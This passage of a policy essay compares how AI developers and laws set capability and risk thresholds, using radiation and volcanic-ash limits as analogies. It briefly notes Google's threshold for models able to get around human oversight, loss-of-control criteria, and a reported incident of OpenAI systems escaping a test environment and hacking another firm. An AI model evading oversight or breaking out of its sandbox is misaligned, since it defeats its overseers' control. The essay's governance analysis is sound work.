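Radiation regulators also assume that no dose is safe. They use the linear no-threshold model, in which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, right down to zero. But they have never tried to enforce a limit of zero, which would be impossible because everyone receives some radiation from rocks, air and space.

The model is very hard to test at low doses. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a small increase is hard to detect among so many deaths. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 1 rem (10 millisieverts), about three times what an American gets from natural sources in a year. At a commonly used risk of 5% per sievert, the dose would cause 50 extra cancer deaths. But about 20,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone typically moves that total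 up or down by about 126. Researchers would need to study roughly 2.5 million people for the extra deaths to reach even twice the random variation, and differences in smoking or diet could still hide them.

The regulators' solution has two parts. The first is a limit on dose, set at a risk people will tolerate. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer was roughly the same as the risk of death in other industries. The limit is 5 rem a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection uses much the same science but recommends an average of 2 rem a year, because science alone doesn't determine how much risk is tolerable.

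The second part is a duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even below the limit. If every bit of dose carries some risk, it makes sense to remove whatever is cheap to remove. This is close to applying the cost rule repeatedly until the next reduction would cost more than it is worth.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, which, according to the order, lacked a "sound scientific basis" (quoted by the American Institute of Physics). He also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, below which a plant would need few further precautions.

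The NRC kept the linear model. In its proposed rule of July 2026, it found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the workers' annual limit. The NRC had reached a similar view in 2021, when it rejected petitions based on the argument that low doses are good for people.

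But the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, arguing that "reasonably" has lost its meaning in practice and that plants feel obliged to make any possible reduction, however small the benefit. Plants would instead add protections in steps as doses passed set levels below the limit. The NRC (2026) announced that existing dose limits for workers and the public would stay. The standard limits would stay, but the proposal would also let plants apply for higher public limits case by case, and let workers exceed the annual limit if their total dose over several years stayed within bounds.

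The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied lowering the bar on safety and told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity" (Fortune (2026)). Critics reply that the NRC still accepts the science but no longer draws the same conclusion from it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that ALARA should stay because no level of exposure is safe. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses.

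The critics are right that the scientific case for reducing low doses hasn't changed, but that case doesn't determine how much a plant should spend on reducing them, and a vague duty can waste money. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. American agencies usually value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or somewhat more, so under the cost rule the savings would justify the change only if it caused no more than about one extra death a year. On the linear model, one death corresponds to about 2,000 rem added up across everyone exposed, such as an extra 0.02 rem for each of 100,000 people. Nobody knows whether plants would let doses rise by that much, since they could keep their current programmes.

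Those savings leave out a much larger benefit that the government hopes for. The NRC suggests that ALARA may do more harm than low doses of radiation by holding back nuclear power. This is Sunstein's argument about coal, and it could be correct, but it depends on how many more reactors companies would build without ALARA. The savings are only $10.5 million a year, so ALARA seems unlikely to be a major obstacle to building them.

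The NRC has not finished the revision. In March, Nuclear News reported that officials expected to meet the order's 23 November deadline (*NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). But by 1 September the NRC had scheduled the final radiation rule for 17 February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). On that schedule, ALARA still applies to commercial plants in December 2026. The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees.

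### Who should have to prove what

Assigning the burden of proof means deciding who has to produce the evidence and, separately, what happens until they do. With benzene, the government had to produce the evidence, and workers kept breathing the higher dose in the meantime. A food additive stays off the market until its manufacturer produces the evidence.

It usually makes sense for the company that creates a hazard to produce the evidence, because it knows the product best and stands to profit from it. Sunstein cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who favours this arrangement for much the same reason but warns that it can lead to too much regulation. The argument is especially strong for AI, because a developer controls access to the model and can test it before anyone outside the company sees it.

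The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. No developer can prove that none of its users will ever do something terrible with a model, so requiring proof of zero risk amounts to a ban. A more realistic rule would require the developer to show that the risk is below a level others have judged significant, using cautious assumptions where the evidence is thin. UK airlines do something similar when they submit a safety case for flying in thick volcanic ash.

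While testing continues, the rules for access should depend mainly on whether people can undo a mistake. Developers may reasonably allow limited access through an interface, but by default they should wait to publish weights. A zero limit is easiest to defend for a narrow, irreversible act, such as publishing the weights of a model that has already helped novices with the hardest steps of making a pandemic virus. The harm could be enormous and permanent, few legitimate users need those weights, and everyone can tell whether the developer has published them. A zero limit on biological knowledge in general meets none of these conditions.

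The question of who should have to prove harm also arises when someone wants to loosen a rule. Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that the NRC should not weaken its radiation rules without new research (American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026)). Her argument is persuasive for radiation, where the existing rules rest on decades of data, but it would have been less persuasive for volcanic ash in 2010, when the zero limit itself had little evidence behind it. When a threshold began as a guess, as most AI thresholds did, a developer that wants to raise it should have to give reasons, but shouldn't have to refute evidence that never existed. Someone other than the developer should judge those reasons, since a company under commercial pressure will tend to find its own arguments convincing.

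## How do AI developers and laws define their thresholds now?

For now, developers write their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether their reasons for them are good enough. California and the European Union require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, but neither has set the capability level at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is at version 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also at version 2. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but two weeks later it used version 2 to rate Astra Critical.

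| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Cyber offence | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic training, or replace scarce experts | No threshold | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of progress |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, or help experts create new threats | Automate attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or on the best-defended ones | Act as a skilled assistant to every researcher, or improve itself |
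| Google | Uplift causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Sufficient uplift" for the same scale of harm | Progress "substantially accelerating", or full automation of a team's work |
| Meta | "Substantially contribute" to a weapons scenario | "Substantially contribute" to a cyber scenario | Progress too fast for the company to evaluate |

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic's first threshold covers existing weapons and people with a basic technical background, and its second covers professionals making new weapons. A model reaches the second threshold when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The new weapon would have to be able to do at least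 as much harm as COVID-19.

When a model crosses this second line, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not get much help from the model or steal it. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation on its own. Meeting it would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to stop most hacking by leading states.

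Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made stricter written commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

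OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

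Google sets its critical level at the point where people with low to medium resources gain enough help to cause severe additional harm in certain reference scenarios. It then prepares a safety case, which an internal body must accept before general release. It recommends only moderately strong protection for the model's weights, because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal them.

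Meta starts from three outcomes it wants to prevent: moderately skilled people acquiring known medium-impact weapons, experts acquiring known high-impact ones, and experts developing new ones. For each outcome, it describes scenarios and tests whether the model could "substantially contribute" to them. If it could, Meta releases the model only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

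These frameworks measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Meta with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. These baselines don't rise as public models improve, so a new model can reach a threshold even if it offers nothing that a rival's model doesn't. That is sensible for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, since otherwise each developer could justify omitting them by pointing to its rivals' models. Google can still consider rivals' models later, when it decides how much risk to accept.

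None of the four developers specifies how many more people would have to succeed, or how much more often. Google doesn't define "severe" either. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 is the clearest indication of scale, but two evaluation teams could accept it and still disagree about whether a model had replaced the specialist.

### Cyber offence

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations as a capability the company was still investigating, without deciding what level called for stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the category, about six months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic gives the highest priority, and the company has separate rules against cyber misuse.

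OpenAI's High level covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The level determines which safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI can still release High models to the public. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI treated the new GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology while expanding access to ChatGPT.

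Google's cyber threshold is almost circular. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Evaluators can tell from this which kind of harm matters, but not how much uplift is enough to cause it. Google recommends the same moderate protection for model weights here as at its biology threshold, partly because defenders can also automate their work.

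Meta's thresholds are closer to being testable. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find, using much less time or money. Testers can at least try a model on flaws of known difficulty. Other scenarios cover break-ins at normally secured organisations and automated scams. All these scenarios must lead to large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", but Meta doesn't put a figure on the loss.

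### Automated AI research

Developers' thresholds are closest to numerical for models that do AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that AI capabilities improve at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

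Suppose developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer whose progress had doubled could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. A model reaches OpenAI's much lower High level if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

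Google also has two levels. The first is for models that make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the second is for models that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google recommends RAND level 3 security for the first and level 4 for the second. It can judge whether models have reached these levels partly from its own progress, because it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does to automate AI research.

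Meta treats the problem as a possible loss of control, in which new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Whether a model crosses this threshold depends on the company as well as the model, because the same model might no longer cross it if Meta tested twice as fast. That is reasonable if the testing is equally good.

In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared its threshold met, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what current models had done. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both judgments can be true because the policy counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

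Counting expected progress lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete, which is useful when progress is fast. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts they would need. METR saw an unredacted version of the company's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Setting the threshold at a factor of 2 narrowed the disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed it, but didn't end it. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

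Crossing the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to a programme of work. It plans to log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and test whether its models have dangerous tendencies. It must also get a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether it must do so when it has met the threshold only because of what it expects of future models.

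The programme doesn't include a pause. Even so, on 30 November, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had clarified in April that it was free to pause whether or not its policy required it.

### Google's critical and tracked levels

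Google has two kinds of capability threshold. It sets critical capability levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels, which are lower and cover harm that is "significant but not severe".

So far, only two tracked levels exist, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. The second covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. Cyber offence has a critical level but no tracked one.

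Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards for a model at either kind of level, but it requires a safety case only at a critical level. The ash zones of May 2010 similarly had stricter conditions at higher concentrations. But the boundary between "significant" and "severe" harm is a matter of opinion, rather than a number as it was for the ash zones.

The tracked level for stealth also reverses the usual burden of proof. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards, so inconclusive tests are enough. For a critical level, Google must conclude that the model has the capability, which gives it more room to treat a model as safe when tests are inconclusive.

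Google builds in a margin by setting alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. The alerts are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google decides that the critical level is still distant, Google may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but a margin offers less protection if developers can adjust it after seeing the result.

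### Why developers avoid numbers

The main reason developers give is that tests go out of date. Anthropic's first policy prescribed some testing methods in detail, but in October 2024 it replaced them with more general requirements. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It later concluded that fixed lists of safeguards were also too rigid.

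Meta has no fixed set of evaluations because it considers the science too young for one. It sets its thresholds by the outcomes it wants to prevent, which it expects to change less than models' capabilities do. It keeps the detailed steps of its threat scenarios secret while it works out how to balance transparency and security. Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it may choose specific safeguards only after a model has reached a capability level.

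These are good reasons not to commit to specific tests, but weaker reasons not to commit to what the tests should establish. A developer could decide that a model crosses the line if it raises novices' success at a certain laboratory task from 5% to 15%, and still improve how it measures success. Toxicologists likewise choose the effect that defines a benchmark dose before they work out which dose causes it.

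Numerical thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0 came out. The first revision clarified that progress had to double, not researchers' productivity. The second clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Still, a vague threshold might have hidden these problems for longer.

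Anthropic acknowledges that vagueness also has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that showing a model was below its AI research threshold already required assessments "more subjective than we would like", which is a good reason to have someone else check them.

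### Computing power as a legal threshold

Legislators need a test that doesn't depend on a company's judgement, and they have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, this is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

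The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26. A model the size of Llama 3.1 would fall between the two thresholds. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used 10^26, but set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

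Computing power has advantages for a regulator. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. Computing power is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

But compute is a crude proxy for danger because developers keep learning to do more with less of it. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is roughly what researchers have estimated for language models. A dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years (10^26 divided by 27), which is below even the European threshold. Training compute also doesn't reflect what a model was trained on, and a small model trained on data about viruses may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on unrelated text. Nor does it account for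 improvements after training, when a model may solve harder problems if it has better tools or more time to work on each answer.

Compute makes more sense as a screen for deciding which models need closer study, like toxicologists' default limit for untested chemicals. European law lets a developer argue that its model is less risky than its compute suggests. It also lets the European Commission designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk for other reasons, such as how many people use them. California must review its definitions every year from 2027, but the threshold stays at 10^26 operations unless legislators change the law.

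### Harm in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

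A risk threshold combines severity and probability, but the law gives a number only for severity, so a developer still has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50 deaths is "material". The law also counts only harm from a single incident, which leaves out a million small frauds that add up to $1 billion, although Meta's scenarios include automated scams.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to recognise catastrophic capabilities. They must follow it or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. They choose the thresholds themselves, and the law does not ban a model for crossing one. A company could therefore set a very high threshold and still comply, provided it published the threshold and acted on it.

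The same word can also mean different things in a company's policy and in the law. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms far beyond 50 deaths, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53 in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

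In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was then stricter than California's law. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the definitions close to California's, including the figure of 50 people. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

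### The European code of practice

The AI Act defines systemic risk in words, as a large impact on public health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread widely. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the act's requirements.

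Signatories must consider four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also explain why the risk at each tier is or is not acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

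Unlike California's law, the code thus requires a measurable threshold and a margin, but it lets the developer choose the size of both. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law. It could in principle challenge a margin that looked too thin, though it would need its own view of where the danger begins.

### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they drew from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process.

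The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas, because companies generally didn't quantify how much risk they would accept. They also rarely specified which capabilities would make them pause development, and they rarely had a systematic way to look for risks nobody had thought of.

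The finding on risk tolerance is probably the most reliable, since readers can check for themselves whether a framework contains such a number. The percentages are less reliable because they depend on the choice of criteria and the weight given to each, and another group might reasonably choose differently. The combined framework's 52% could mean that the whole industry is careless, or that some of the criteria, which come from older industries, are impractical for AI. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since replaced or revised their frameworks.

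A scoring exercise of this kind assesses documents, so a company can improve its score by writing better ones, and a numerical limit is especially easy to add. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, wrote in its 2025 framework that it would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the requests it was supposed to refuse. This limit is clear and testable, but it measures how often the model fails to refuse, not how much harm those answers could do.

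## Should an AI threshold be stated as capability, uplift or expected harm?

As xAI's limit illustrates, a developer often has to choose between a threshold that is easier to measure and one that is closer to harm. The three main quantities a threshold can use are capability, uplift and expected harm. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm each success would cause.

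| | Capability | Uplift | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to know | What the model can do with good tools and prompting | How well people do with the model and without it | How many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the model and the test | Anyone who can also recruit and supervise two groups of people | Probably no single organisation |
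| How it fails | It leaves out users, attackers and defences | Too few participants, a poor baseline or the wrong task | Guesses look like measurements |

Capability tests are usually the cheapest, and outsiders can repeat them. But a model's score stays the same when more criminals start using the model or when hospitals improve their defences.

Uplift is closer to harm than capability is, but measuring it well takes a large trial. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to building a virus, about half of them with access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5 of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks, compared with 4 of the 77 who also had LLMs. With so few successes, even a trial of this size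 could not rule out that AI had cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

Whether a developer passes or fails an uplift threshold can also depend on which task it chooses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that when novices worked on biology problems at a computer, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both results may be right, since a model can explain a procedure to someone who still can't carry it out.

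People often express uplift as a ratio, which can mislead. Tripling a success rate from 0.01% to 0.03% adds two successes in 10,000 attempts, while raising it from 10% to 12% adds 200.

Expected harm avoids that problem and measures very different dangers in the same unit. However, the information it requires is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

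### Using a risk limit to place a capability threshold

In their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed using a limit on risk to set a capability threshold. A company first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It then traces the ways a model could lead to harm and estimates the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. This capability becomes the threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding what to release.

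The risk limit helps set the capability threshold but doesn't fully determine it, and it doesn't decide releases on its own. A company whose estimated risk exceeds the limit might, for example, have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues give the limit this modest role because risk estimates are still unreliable, and they would rely on it more if the estimates improved.

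Stating the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

Somebody also has to choose the limit, and other industries offer little guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the annual probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

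Even so, this division of labour is sensible, because it gives evaluators something they can test and lets everyone else see how much risk the threshold is supposed to allow.

### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to derive common minimum thresholds for all the leading developers. For cyber and biological misuse, they start from the expected harm of each kind of attack in a year:

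*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that each succeeds and *h* the harm of a success. What matters for a threshold is the difference that AI makes:

added harm = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

The values marked 0 describe a world without AI, and those marked 1 describe a world with it. The last factor is a number for the release condition, which is 1 when the public can use the model through an interface.

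Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The harm is $20 million a year. A new model attracts more criminals and makes them better at the fraud, so there are now 2,000 attempts a year and 6% succeed. The harm rises to $120 million, of which the model has added $100 million. If restricting access to the model cuts the added harm to a tenth, it falls to $10 million. The one-tenth multiplier has to apply to the added harm rather than the total, because the original criminals can carry on without the model.

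An uplift trial would have shown that the model tripled the success rate, but harm rose sixfold because attempts also doubled. More attempts alone would have added $20 million, and a higher success rate alone would have added $40 million. The other $40 million of the increase comes from the two together.

The same example shows how to turn a risk limit into a capability threshold. Suppose society will accept $50 million of added harm a year, and the number of attempts stays at 2,000. With public access, the model reaches the limit when it raises the success rate to 3.5%, because the harm is then $70 million, or $50 million above the baseline. With restricted access, it reaches the limit at 26%. The same risk limit gives a different capability threshold for each release condition, and evaluators only have to check the success rate. However, both thresholds will be wrong if the guess about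 the number of attempts is wrong.

Anterola and colleagues build on a method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. The method is meant to support statements such as "a model that scores above this level will, with 90% confidence, cause expected damage of more than $1 billion a year". Later evidence can disprove such a statement much more easily than one that relies on a word like "significantly".

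### An estimate for cybercrime

The cyber calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten kinds of attack, from stealing passwords to disrupting critical infrastructure. They then estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each.

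For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and a cost of $4 million per success. They also assume that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, which comes to $12 billion a year (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million). With public access, the total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

| Release condition | Multiplier for low-skilled criminals | Multiplier for the most capable states | Added harm per year |
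|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.6 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal staff only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetting does less to stop states because their agents can pose as legitimate customers. On these figures, a developer would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that public access creates to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The $1 billion comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total.

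Anterola and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations. The worldwide total comes from an outside source, but the way they divide it among attacks, the extra attempts and the multipliers are their own guesses. The 60% is the model's success rate on a simulated company network. When they multiplied estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They also leave out any benefit from defenders using AI.

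A more basic problem is that the result barely depends on the model's capability. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other attacks by less sophisticated criminals, so by the same calculation a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. A $1 billion limit would therefore have ruled out public access to much weaker models that people were already using.

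The estimate could also be too low because it counts only extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, attacks on large companies alone would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The cyber threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all. They wisely don't base it on the dollar figures. The dollar calculation is more useful for comparing release conditions, since an error in the $500 billion figure changes every row of the table by the same proportion. The comparison still depends on the multipliers, which nobody has measured.

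*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risk, even though the European code of practice requires developers to use them. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to do the same.

### Access as exposure

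A dose limit for volcanic ash lets an aircraft cross thicker ash if the crossing is short. Similarly, a threshold that accounts for release conditions lets a developer offer a more capable model if fewer people have access to it. In this analogy, capability is like the concentration of ash, and access is like the time spent in it.

But a pilot can plan how long to spend in the ash, whereas access to a model can change overnight. Someone may steal the weights and publish them, or the developer may publish them itself. Models with published weights are easier to manipulate and may lack oversight, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In the cyber estimate, publishing the weights instead of limiting access to vetted users would multiply the added harm by more than 400.

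Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT and other American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

Anterola and colleagues include leaks in their formula, but their multipliers assume leaks are very unlikely. If published weights have a multiplier of 2, then a multiplier of 0.001 for vetted access allows at most a 1-in-2,000 chance each year that the weights become public. If the chance were 1 in 200, leaks would add about $0.7 billion of expected harm a year, bringing the total for vetted access to roughly $1 billion. The near-zero multiplier for internal use also looks too low. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026)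 reports that OpenAI's own systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company.

This objection is a good reason to separate two decisions. How well a developer protects the weights should depend on the model's capability, whatever the release condition, because anyone who steals the weights can bypass every restriction on access. Who may use the model can depend on the expected harm under a particular release condition. Clarkson and Simpson's proposal for volcanic ash has a similar structure. It limits the dose, but it also forbids flying in more than 5 milligrams per cubic metre, however short the flight.

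### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and concluded that they could not defend any number. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, so researchers can correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted, so nobody has measured the overall chance of success, and any casualty figures are hypothetical.

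Current models help an attacker most with information, while practical laboratory work remains a serious obstacle. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the information right and a 1% chance of managing all the practical steps, for an overall chance of 0.5%. Perfect information would only double that to 1%.

This is less reassuring if there are several routes around an obstacle. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 27% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9³). It is unclear how many of the practical obstacles have several routes around them, and automated laboratories may make others easier to overcome.

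Anterola and colleagues specify how a future threshold would work but don't give a number. Experts would estimate the uplift at the hardest practical steps, including their uncertainty, and a simulation would combine the estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the overall uplift exceeded a level set in advance, such as a doubling. Because the rule uses the upper end of the estimate, greater uncertainty generally makes it stricter, as with toxicologists' benchmark dose. The expert estimates the rule needs don't exist yet.

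### Forecasts as a dose-response curve

Analysts can still quantify biological risk by relying openly on judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. In its main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. Without new safeguards, the number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%.

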